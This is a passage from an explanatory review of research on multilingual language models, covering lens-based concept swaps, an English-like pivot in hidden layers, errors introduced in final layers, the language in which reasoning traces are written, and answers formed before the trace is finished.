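The edit may be too weak. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, such as the capital or the continent of a country. The answer changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between numbers never worked.

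The edits failed most often when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failures with numbers. The model may do small sums outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers in directions that don't line up with the number words. In the second case, the model would still depend on the concept, but the researchers would have edited the wrong direction.

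A swap can fail even when the model is using the concept, as happens with words that span several tokens. The model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" does not change the answer. Swapping directions built for the whole names changes it to "German", which shows that the composer was part of the computation. Languages whose words break into many tokens will have more such cases, so a lower success rate in Russian than in English could come from tokenization alone.

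A model can also undo an edit. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the swap experiments on models that run the same layers several times. One of them, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. Each pass tends to reconstruct the original concept, so an edit had to stay in place through all the remaining passes to have an effect. Elsewhere in the paper, removing one direction seemed to make no difference, but removing ten did. Ordinary models run each layer only once, but their later layers might also recompute a concept from the unedited parts of the prompt.

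Even a successful swap does not show how the model relates its concepts to each other, such as who thanks whom in a story. *A Bag of Concepts?* (November 2026) tested whether lens directions help assign these roles. Changing the directions did not affect how the three models assigned roles, but it did shift two of the models' statements about who had which role.

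## What can go wrong between a hidden concept and the written word

If swapping a concept in the middle layers can change what a model writes in Chinese, those layers matter to anyone who wants to know where a written answer came from. Schut and colleagues think, based on their lens and steering results, that multilingual models perform key reasoning steps in a space shaped by English, in a way that is "not transparent to system users".

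### The argument from the pivot and its reply

According to this argument, a model writing a French chain of thought decides what to say in a space close to English, so a reader who sees only the French doesn't see the decision, and the text may be misleading.

A chain of thought can be faithful even when it is written in a different language from the one the model's hidden states resemble, as long as the written words mean the same as the concepts behind them. If the model settles on the concept of water and writes "eau", a French reader learns exactly what an English reader would learn from "water". Neither reader sees the decision itself, because hidden states are lists of numbers whichever language they resemble.

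The argument therefore also needs the premise that the meaning changes somewhere between the concept and the word. Wendler and colleagues left open whether the English bias they found in Llama-2 does any harm. Other studies have since found cases where a model loses the right word in its last layers, blurs a distinction that English doesn't make, or gives different answers to the same question in different languages. Some of these cases support the argument better than others.

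### A right answer that becomes a wrong word

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama-2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto). Someone reading only the Chinese answer would conclude that the model had failed to retrieve the capital, when it had retrieved it but failed to produce it in Chinese.

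The example comes from a set of 2,619 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals and religions. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2 on these facts in 12 languages and a small version of BLOOM in seven. When Llama-2 answered correctly, the right word rose in the lens's ranking in both English and the target language from about layer 12. At layer 28 of 32, the English word began to fall while the target-language word kept rising. When Llama-2 answered incorrectly, the middle layers looked much the same, but a wrong word overtook the right one at the end.

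They then tried to skip the faulty step by replacing the model's last layers with a linear map from a late layer to the final one. They fitted a separate map for each language, using facts that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in Llama-2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM, so the late states contained some answers that the model failed to write. But the net gain was only about 15 per cent of each model's errors, and the rest may have other causes.

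Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, tried to measure how many errors arise this way. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They counted the middle layers as successful if the lens showed a correct translation in any language except the source language. The share of errors due to the last step is then

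$$\frac{\text{words right in the middle layers} - \text{words right in the output}}{\text{words wrong in the output}}$$

If the middle layers get 300 of the 400 words right and the output gets 120 right, the share is 180/280, or 64 per cent. Averaged over the target languages, the results were:

| Source language | Aya-23-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72% | 68% |
| Hindi | 60% | 58% |
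| Telugu | 18% | 52% |

The share of errors that arose in the last step, after the middle layers had found the right concept, was highest for target languages with little training data. It reached 91 per cent for Spanish to Marathi in Llama and 82 per cent for Spanish to Catalan in Aya. Aya's share was low for Telugu because its middle layers found the right concept for only a quarter of the words, so most of its errors came earlier. In a smaller test on four language pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost fewer answers in the last step, but the share was still high.

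English made up 48.5 per cent of the correct middle-layer outputs in Llama and 30.7 per cent in Aya, and most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages. For instance, during translation of the Spanish word "lento" ("slow") into Uzbek, the lens showed the Vietnamese word "chậm". This kind of loss can occur whenever the model can express a concept in some languages but not in others, even if the pivot isn't English.

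The scoring probably makes the last step look worse than it is. The middle layers could match an accepted answer at any of several layers and in any of 35 languages, while the output had one chance in one language. The lists of accepted answers also averaged 7.5 words per concept in English but only 2.3 in Marathi and 1.4 in Catalan. A good Catalan synonym that was missing from the list therefore counted as a translation failure if the middle layers had shown the English word.

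The share also depends on the task. In word translation, the prompt supplies the concept and the model only has to understand it. When a model has to recall a fact, more can go wrong before the last step. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on facts in six languages. In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3 per cent, the right English answer never ranked first, so there was no correct answer hidden behind the wrong one.

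Lu and colleagues also found that gaps in vocabulary don't fully explain the failed conversions, because the model could have written many of the missing words. It got 56.1 per cent of the answers right when asked to translate them directly, but only 21.3 per cent when it had to recall the fact and answer in the target language. They then took the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of prompt and added it at layer 21 while the model was recalling facts. Among cases with the right English answer in the middle layers, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6 to 67.7 per cent.

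Patching gives causal evidence for the earlier kind of failure. Qian and Scherrer used reading-comprehension questions that Gemma-3-4B got wrong in one language and right in another. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 22 per cent when they patched layer 16 and 71 per cent when they patched layer 17. Patching in a state from a different question left accuracy near chance. The answers were option letters, so the model had no word to translate at the end. The failing runs must have gone wrong by about the middle of the model.

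A mismatch between the hidden word and the written one is sometimes an improvement. In the school-year question from Zhong and colleagues, Llama-2's later layers replaced a wrong "September" with the correct "April". If the last layers can correct an answer as well as spoil one, they do more than translate, and the English-looking word in the middle layers may not yet be a decision. This also weakens the argument's first premise.

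### A distinction that English lacks

A pivot could also lose information from the input. Japanese normally uses different words for an older brother, 兄 (ani), and a younger one, 弟 (otōto). Suppose a Japanese problem says that Ken is 10 and that there are three years between Ken and his ani. The brother is 13, but he would be 7 if the problem had said otōto.

A model that reduced the words for "older brother" and "younger brother" to the English concept "brother" could no longer tell whether to add or subtract. It might subtract and answer 7, while still writing 兄 ("older brother") in its reasoning because it can copy the word from the question. A reader would see the right premise and a wrong calculation, with nothing in the text to explain the mistake.

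Real models probably don't lose this much. Later layers can read the hidden state at 兄, which may still record which brother is older. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) offer some evidence that models keep such distinctions in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*. They studied emotion words in bilingual Korean–English models, including 19 Korean words with no single-word English equivalent and 27 English words with no single-word Korean equivalent. They measured how close each word's vector was to that of the nearest word in the other language. For each direction, they repeated this in 4,000 variants of the vector space, varying the model, layer and processing.

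Words without an equivalent in the other language were further from their nearest neighbour than other words in 94 per cent of the variants from Korean to English and 97 per cent from English to Korean. We would expect no difference if the models simply replaced each such word with the closest one in the other language. But the vectors came mostly from the first layer or the last few, and the pivot is supposed to be in the middle layers. The models were also trained only on Korean and English, so they may keep Korean distinctions better than a model trained mostly on English.

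Models' written output gives more reason for concern. Jung and colleagues cite a study by Khishigsuren and colleagues in which translation systems made larger errors of meaning on sentences with kinship words like "brother" that have no direct equivalent in the target language. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) describes a similar problem with words that have several meanings. English "tie" can mean a necktie or something that fastens, but French "cravate" normally means only the necktie. One model wrote "Les arbres étaient liés avec des cravates", meaning the trees were tied together with neckties.

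Here the reader does get a misleading word. The French is grammatical, and only someone who thinks of the English word can recover the likely intended meaning.

Badanin and colleagues took 100 English words with many meanings and translated them into nine languages. They asked 16 models for five meanings of each translated word, and a judge model checked the answers against dictionaries. The share of invalid meanings ranged from 20 per cent for Apertus-70B to 41 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In French, the share was 17.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18 per cent for GPT-4.1. In a follow-up with Llama models, about 70 per cent of the rejected meanings were valid in English.

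These rates overstate how often such errors occur in ordinary writing, because a model that must list five meanings for a French word with only two has to invent three. Badanin and colleagues intend the test to rank models. They did not examine hidden states, so an English meaning could come from a shared concept near "tie" or from poor translations in the French training data.

### An answer that depends on the language of the question

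The Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992, according to a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year when asked in Hindi but often gets it wrong in Hebrew.

If the model computes a wrong year and writes that year in Hebrew, the text matches the computation, so the error doesn't necessarily make the text unfaithful. But someone who tests the model in one language and assumes it works the same way in another could be misled.

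In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn argue that such differences arise because models work in separate regions for different languages. They gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. At each layer they tested, they used the logit lens to compare two probabilities:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{answer choices in the language of the question})}{p(\text{the same choices in English})}$$

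A positive value means the state is closer to the language of the question. In the smaller models, the value was negative in the middle layers, as expected if they use English as a pivot. In the largest Gemma model, it was positive from layer 22 on. Larger models were more accurate, but their answers were only slightly more consistent across languages.

Lim and colleagues also found that models tended to be less accurate and less consistent in languages where this value was higher, but the strength of the link varied. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the value's correlation with consistency was −0.9 on one set of questions, −0.4 on another and 0.0 on a third.

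One problem with the comparison is that the prompt lists the answer choices in the language of the question but not in English, so a model could raise the value by preparing to copy from the prompt. Larger models may be better at this. But a map of the hidden states, which doesn't depend on the lens, supports the same conclusion. In the middle layers, states for different languages mostly overlapped in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and formed tighter clusters by language in the 27-billion-parameter one.

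Steering gives some causal support. Adding a vector pointing from a language's states towards the English ones made the smallest Gemma model more accurate and more consistent with its English answers. Pushing the states the other way made its answers diverge. The method did much less for larger models, which are supposed to have separated their languages most.

A training experiment also fits this account. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with rewards pooled across languages to make two 7-billion-parameter models more consistent. They linked this training to less specialisation by language inside the models.

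Piratla and colleagues think the main problem is that models are less sure of their answers in some languages, not that they can't use in one language what they learned in another. When a model is asked about Kreeda Bharti in other languages, its answers scatter around the right year. If it couldn't use what it learned in Hindi when prompted in Hebrew, its guesses could fall almost anywhere in history. The researchers also sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The more of these they combined, the more closely the answers agreed across languages. They estimate that in 90 to 95 per cent of cases the model has the same preferred answer in both languages and is just less sure of it in one.

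They didn't look at hidden states, so both groups could be partly right. A model might process Hindi and Hebrew in separate regions and still arrive at a noisier version of the same answer in Hebrew. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that as models have improved, the inconsistency between languages has moved to harder tasks, and that it is more common for rarer facts.

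Some of the measured differences between languages come from errors in the tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found translation errors in MGSM, a widely used set of school maths problems. In one problem, the English version says that every second glass costs 60 per cent of the full price of $5, while the German version discounts every glass after the first. Four glasses would cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that reads both versions correctly will give different answers.

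If Lim and colleagues are right, the pivot argument should matter less for larger models. A model that processes a French question in a French region of its internal representations makes no decision in English that a French reader could miss. But its French reasoning would be harder to judge from tests in English.

### From short answers to long reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from single words, short facts and multiple-choice questions. Bafna and colleagues limit their claim to word translation, and say that for longer tasks it may not be clear what counts as a correct answer in the middle layers. When they decoded a few whole sentences as an illustration, the middle layers mixed English with the target language, sometimes within a single phrase.

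*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) gives an example from longer reasoning. A model was asked, in a language other than English, about someone who sent two letters to each of several people. It reasoned in English, took this to mean two letters in total, and got the answer wrong, but it answered correctly when it reasoned in the language of the question. This is the same kind of loss as in the word experiments, except that here the model wrote the mistranslation down, so a reader could catch it by comparing the reasoning with the question.

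In a long trace, a wrong word can also affect later reasoning, because the model reads its own text back. Suppose a model reasoning in Chinese is planning a trip to Canada's capital and writes that the capital is 多伦多 (Toronto), although its middle layers represented "Ottawa". If it then plans a trip to Toronto, it has used the written error as a premise, and the text is a good guide to the reasoning that follows. If it retrieves Ottawa again and plans a trip there, the sentence about Toronto played no part in the plan. None of these studies tested which happens.

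## The language in which models write their reasoning

Many reasoning models write their traces in English or Chinese and switch to the user's language only for the answer. The examples so far assumed instead that a model asked a question in French also reasons in French. An English or Chinese trace may be closer to the language that the hidden states resemble, but it is of little use to someone who can't read it.

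### The languages that traces fall back on

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open models on 370 questions in 11 languages. The questions came from AIME (a US mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MGSM (school maths). They told each model which language to think in and ran a language-detection program on the traces. One of the models was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on reasoning data from its model R1. On AIME questions, with the question and the requested trace in the same language, it did the following:

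| Language | Trace in that language | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|
| French | 3% | English (97%) |
| Japanese | 9% | Chinese (80%) |
| Swahili | 25% | English (75%) |
| Thai | 42% | Chinese (36%) |
| German | 96% | English (2%) |
| Telugu | 97% | English (3%) |
| Russian | Almost 100% | None |

The amount of training data doesn't explain this order, because French has far more text online than Telugu. Sharing an alphabet with English doesn't explain it either, since the models still reasoned in German. The switch to English or Chinese is easier to explain. Qi and colleagues point out that these are the most common languages in the models' training data. DeepSeek lists the switching as a limitation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and suggests that R1 reasons better in these two languages because its base model learned mainly from them.

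Harder questions make the switch more likely. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models in eight languages. In one model, only English and Russian traces stayed consistent as the maths got harder. The language can also vary between prompts. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) found that R1 wrote about half of its traces in English and half in Italian when answering questions about Italian proverbs. Only R1 and Qwen 3 provided full traces in that study. The other models gave summaries, so outsiders know much less about which language the leading closed models reason in.

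### Traces that mix languages

Some reasoning traces change language partway through. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on 500 maths problems in Chinese and English. The model switched language in 77.4 per cent of its responses to the Chinese versions, about seven times per problem on average, but in only 0.6 per cent of those to the English versions.

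Many of the switches lasted only a phrase. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model used the English word "undefined", which is one token. The Chinese equivalents take two, and one of them can also mean "pointless". The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When it got stuck, it sometimes switched to English and did not switch back, though it often still failed to solve the problem.

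Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied more languages, using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Models mixed languages most when the puzzle was in neither English nor Chinese, and generally mixed them more as the number of characters rose from two to eight. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output responded to Arabic puzzles in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese.

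Wang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the hidden states and recorded the script of the top token at each layer. For Hindi puzzles in the Llama model, Latin script dominated until the final layers. As puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in both the hidden layers and the traces. For Hindi and Arabic in three models, the correlations between the two shares ranged from 0.72 to 0.996.

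Wang and colleagues conclude that language mixing reflects a preference inside the model. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Each uses seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. Some of the correlation may also be automatic, because a model about to write an English word must favour that word in its upper layers.

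*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) describes a more orderly kind of mixing in s1, a family of Qwen models fine-tuned on just 1,000 English reasoning traces. Before this training, the models answered in the language of the question, and afterwards they reasoned in English. For questions in the four languages examined, at least 92.5 per cent of the sentences in the traces were purely English. Most of the others quoted a phrase from the question and then discussed it.

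In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white. The model quoted the phrase for "half of that", identified "that" as the blue fibre, and considered how a different Japanese wording would have changed the sum. Quoting keeps the original wording in the trace. In the earlier example about Ken's brother, an English trace that quoted 兄 ("older brother") would preserve the fact that he is older, which the English word "brother" omits.

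### How training favours English traces

R1 and QwQ learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This can change the language of the trace even if the reward doesn't depend on language.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem in Ukrainian, four with a Ukrainian trace and four with an English one. One of the Ukrainian attempts and three of the English ones are correct. In GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek used, what counts is how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. Leaving out a rescaling step, the numbers are:

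| Attempts | Reward for correctness | Relative to average | With language reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, Ukrainian | 1 | +0.5 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 wrong, Ukrainian | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 correct, English | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 wrong, English | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

With a reward for correctness alone, the Ukrainian attempts add up to −1 and the English ones to +1, so training shifts the model towards English. The last two columns add the language-consistency reward from *DeepSeek-R1*:

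$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

DeepSeek adds this reward directly to the others. In the example, it reverses the shift, so the model moves towards Ukrainian. But a wrong answer with a Ukrainian trace now gets the same total reward as a correct answer with an English trace, which is one way such a reward can reduce accuracy.

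*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows this drift in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school maths problems in Ukrainian. The model's accuracy rose from 54 to 71 per cent, while the share of Ukrainian words in its traces fell from 83 per cent to almost zero. Adding a language-consistency reward kept the traces in Ukrainian but made the gain in accuracy smaller. Making the model's attempts less random during training instead kept about 80 per cent of the words Ukrainian, and accuracy reached 64 to 66 per cent. Less random attempts also explore fewer solutions, so the language may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

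The drift depended on the model as well as the language. The Llama model stopped writing in Ukrainian but mostly kept writing in Thai, while a small Qwen model did the reverse. Harder training problems increased the drift. The Qwen model wrote 94 per cent of its words in Korean after training on school maths, but only 14.5 per cent when the training also included harder problems. *Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which its model, trained without a reward for language consistency, became more accurate but answered every question in English.

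DeepSeek tested the effect of its language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The language consistency of the traces declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Maths performance was about the same with the reward, and coding performance was slightly lower. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite this result as a sign that mixing languages may help models reason, but a slight loss on coding alone is weak evidence for that.

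Li and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training, and the ones trained with verifiable rewards generally mixed languages most. But R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without the consistency reward, mixed less in their test than R1 did, contrary to DeepSeek's description. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always picked the model's most likely next token. They call their claim about the effect of training with verifiable rewards preliminary.

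### Forcing a language with a prefix

As the French traces show, telling a model which language to use may not work. Researchers get better results by writing the first words of the trace themselves. They place a short phrase in the target language straight after the marker that opens the reasoning, and the model continues from there. Qi and colleagues used a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language. These are their results for the two largest models:

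| Model | Test | Traces in the requested language, instruction → prefix | Accuracy, instruction → prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 32B | AIME | 46% → 98% | 26% → 17% |
| | GPQA | 42% → 97% | 40% → 33% |
| | MGSM | 94% → 99% | 70% → 72% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | AIME | 33% → 96% | 45% → 30% |
| | GPQA | 33% → 95% | 54% → 40% |
| | MGSM | 83% → 99% | 75% → 72% |

The prefix reduced each model's number of correct answers by about a third on competition maths, but by little or nothing on school maths. The AIME averages cover every pairing of languages, including some that few people would want, such as a Swahili question with a Thai trace. They don't measure how much accuracy a user would lose by having the trace in their own language.

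Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Nearly all traces were then in the requested language for Thai and Telugu, and around 80 per cent were for Japanese, but accuracy fell on every test. Using 250 solutions recovered very little of the lost accuracy.

Yong and colleagues used MGSM to compare several ways of forcing s1 to reason in the language of the question. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a prefix that forced this left accuracy unchanged at 91 per cent in seven well-resourced languages, including English. In Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, accuracy fell from 81 to 76 per cent, and to 73 per cent when they added an instruction in the target language. The baseline forced the model to reason in English with the same kind of intervention, so the use of a prefix alone can't explain the drop in accuracy.

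### Weaker skill or a hidden pivot

The performance losses from changing the language of the trace suggest that the text affects the answer. They don't show that the answer follows from the written steps, since awkward text might lower performance even if the model doesn't rely on those steps. Researchers test this more directly by cutting traces short or swapping them between languages.

The cause of the losses is also unclear. A model may reason badly in Swahili because it has seen very little Swahili reasoning, or because its hidden states lean towards English and it loses information whenever it writes a step in another language and reads it back. The mismatch alone should cause losses in French and Chinese too, whereas weak skill should cause losses that depend on how well the model has learned to reason in each language.

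Yong and colleagues forced the 14-billion-parameter model s1 to reason in each of 11 languages about questions written in each of those languages. When both the question and the reasoning were in English, it answered 94.4 per cent correctly.

| Language | English question, trace in this language | Question in this language, English trace | Both in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.8% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
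| Chinese | 96.8% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Thai | 94.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Telugu | 84.0% | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Swahili | 84.0% | 59.6% | 44.4% |

On the test's 250 problems, the model solved one fewer French question when it reasoned in French than when it reasoned in English. On English questions, its accuracy fell 10 percentage points when it reasoned in Swahili instead of English. This pattern is better explained by weak skill in Swahili than by a general penalty for leaving English. The table also shows that most of the trouble with Swahili comes before the trace. Accuracy falls 35 points when the question is in Swahili, even if the model reasons in English.

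These are easy problems, and reasoning in French might hurt performance on harder ones. Swahili traces took about 3.5 times as much computation as French ones, probably because the vocabulary splits Swahili words into more pieces. The experiment stopped each trace at 8,000 tokens, so some of the drop in performance in Swahili could come from traces reaching that limit before finishing.

In a second comparison, which holds the model and the language fixed, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English words in response to Chinese questions. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the 500 maths problems but improved on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. They attribute the improvement to training data, in which such exam problems would appear mostly in Chinese. A fixed accuracy penalty for not using an English pivot can't explain why the restriction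 hurt on one set of problems and helped on the other. Li and colleagues also raise a possible flaw in their method, that blocking words might itself do harm, but the exam result shows that it doesn't always.

Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in Hindi puzzles, where restricting traces to Latin script improved accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent relative to Hindi script. But the same restriction lowered accuracy on Chinese puzzles, where a model with an English pivot should have benefited. Accuracy on French puzzles changed little, but the restriction allows both French and English, so this result is not evidence about French traces.

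In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (January 2026) gave Qwen3-8B questions in English and used a prefix to make it think in 15 languages. For each language and layer, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens in all traces, then measured the distance from the English average. They report that the languages occupy distinct regions at every layer they show, including the middle ones. French, German, Spanish and Chinese lie close to English, while Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog lie further away.

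This does not rule out shared concepts. Averaging over many topics tends to cancel out the concepts and leave information about the language. Reducing each language to a single point also hides how much the individual states overlap.

The distances allow a rough test of the mismatch explanation. Xu and Zhang had the models write their final answers to open-ended questions in English, and another model scored the answers' quality out of 100. Qwen3-8B scored 96.8 when it thought in English and 95.5 in both Chinese and Hebrew, although Hebrew is much further from English than Chinese is. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning data, which was in English and Chinese, scored 94.7 when it thought in Chinese and 89.2 in Hebrew. The drop in quality therefore seems to depend more on training than on distance, but this is a weak test because open-ended questions demand little step-by-step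 reasoning.

The same experiment gives another reason to think that the language of the trace affects the model's answers. When Qwen3-8B answered each question 15 times, it gave about 4.3 distinct answers after thinking in English and 5.4 after thinking in another language. Languages further from English generally produced more varied answers.

None of these experiments changes the hidden pivot directly, and the two explanations overlap. A model may be weak at Swahili partly because it has difficulty turning a concept into the right Swahili word, a problem Bafna and colleagues found to be common when models translate into languages with little training data. This is a loss between hidden state and text, but it results from too little training in Swahili and would not affect French in the same way.

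*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is a protocol for a larger study, which has no results yet. Its 47,520 planned runs vary the language of the question and the language of the trace separately, with fixed limits on length. The design should show how much of the disadvantage comes from reading the question and how much from writing the trace, but not whether the second part involves a pivot. To test for a pivot, researchers could compare models that reason equally well in two languages but have different hidden languages, such as an English-centred model and one like LLM-jp, whose middle layers often favour Japanese.

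## Answers formed before the written reasoning is finished

A model may reach its answer before it finishes writing its reasoning, whichever language the trace is in. One way to test this is to interrupt the trace and prompt the model for its answer. Liu, Zhao, Schütze and Hedderich did this in 11 languages in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026). They were looking for latent reasoning, which is computation in the hidden states that reaches a result before the model writes it down.

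### Cutting a trace short

The experiments used three Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning data. The models worked on 250 school maths problems from MGSM and 60 competition problems from AIME, and a prefix kept each trace in the language of the question.

After a model had written a full trace, the researchers split it into sentences and kept only the first part. They cut traces for school problems at every 10 per cent of their length, starting at zero, and traces for competition problems at every 5 per cent. They then closed the reasoning, added a short prompt for a number, and sampled ten answers.

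This gives two quantities for each cut $r$. The accuracy $a(r)$ is the share of problems that the model gets right. The in-text rate $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers that already stand in the visible part of the trace, where the model could simply have copied them. The latent reasoning score combines the two:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here is the calculation for an invented model with only three cuts:

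| Part of the trace kept | Accuracy | In-text rate | Accuracy × (1 − in-text rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The area under the last column is 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.48)/2 = 0.17 for the first half of the trace and 0.5 × (0.48 + 0)/2 = 0.12 for the second, or 0.29 in total. The area under accuracy alone is 0.575, so about half of that area comes from answers that were not yet in the text.

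These are some of the real values for the 32-billion-parameter model on school maths. The last column divides the score by the average accuracy.

| Language | Average accuracy over the cuts | Latent reasoning score | Share of correct answers not yet in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| French | 0.64 | 0.51 | 80% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
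| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |

The score rose with model size, from 0.38 to 0.53 in English and from 0.08 to 0.30 in Swahili. Without any written reasoning, the largest model got about a fifth of the problems right on its first try in English, French and Chinese.

On competition problems the score was close to zero everywhere. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.06 in English and less in every other language. Its accuracy in English, averaged over the cuts, was only 0.18. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model solves 67 per cent of the 2024 problems and 52 per cent of the 2025 ones with full traces of up to about 32,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues allowed only half as many tokens, so the model probably solved fewer in their tests, but most of its correct answers must still have become available late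 in the trace.

### What counts as latent

Liu and colleagues conclude that on school maths the written reasoning mainly serves to "surface an answer that has already been internally computed". Their evidence comes from problems that the model newly gets right from one cut of the trace to the next. In the early and middle parts of the trace, the text usually did not yet contain the correct answer when the model began to get the problem right.

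But the model got these problems wrong until it saw a few more sentences. In the boat problem, the right answer is 12 × 3 − 4 = 32. If the trace is cut after "12 times 3 is 36" and the model answers 32, the score counts the answer as latent, even though the trace already contained the multiplication and the model did only the subtraction without writing it out. The model has no written help only at the cut at zero, and it failed on most problems there.

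Swahili scores low mainly because the model gets fewer Swahili problems right wherever the trace is cut, which could come from trouble understanding the question. Liu and colleagues instead take the low scores as a sign that the model does less in its hidden states in Swahili and relies more on complete traces. That doesn't fit well with the last column of the table, which shows that when the model answered a Swahili problem correctly from a partial trace, the answer was missing from the text at least as often as in English.

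### Recall or calculation

An answer given without reasoning might come from memory, since the school problems have been online for years. Liu and colleagues checked this on the problems that each model had solved without a reasoning trace in at least one of ten attempts, since those are the most likely to have been memorized.

One test changed a single number in each problem, usually by 1 or 2, so that the old answer should no longer be right. Without a reasoning trace, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer for 27 to 47 per cent of the problems, depending on the language. When it could write a new trace, this fell to between 16 and 26 per cent. Some of these old answers were still correct, because about a tenth of the edited problems turned out to have the same answer as before.

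In the other test, Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased each problem without changing its meaning or numbers. The largest model, again without a reasoning trace, solved between 76 per cent (Telugu) and 91 per cent (Chinese) of them. The smallest model solved 70 per cent in English but only 45 per cent in Swahili.

So the models have memorized some answers, but recall of exact wording can't explain most of the early ones. The tests are weaker evidence that the models worked out the rest. The first test measures only whether the old answer disappears, so a model that replaces it with a wrong number also passes. Counting correct answers to the edited problems would have been more informative.

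### Whether the hidden path is English

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the models reach their answers in the same way in every language. They used the logit lens to find the rank of the correct answer at each layer. Within each model, the rank changed across layers in almost the same way in all 11 languages, although the pattern differed between models. In the larger models, the correct answer began to stand out in the middle layers.

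This is some evidence for a shared mechanism, but it can't show that the mechanism is English. The answer is a number, and the test uses the same digits for every language, so there are no separate English and French words to compare through the lens. The test also covers only the first token of each number, which may be a single digit.

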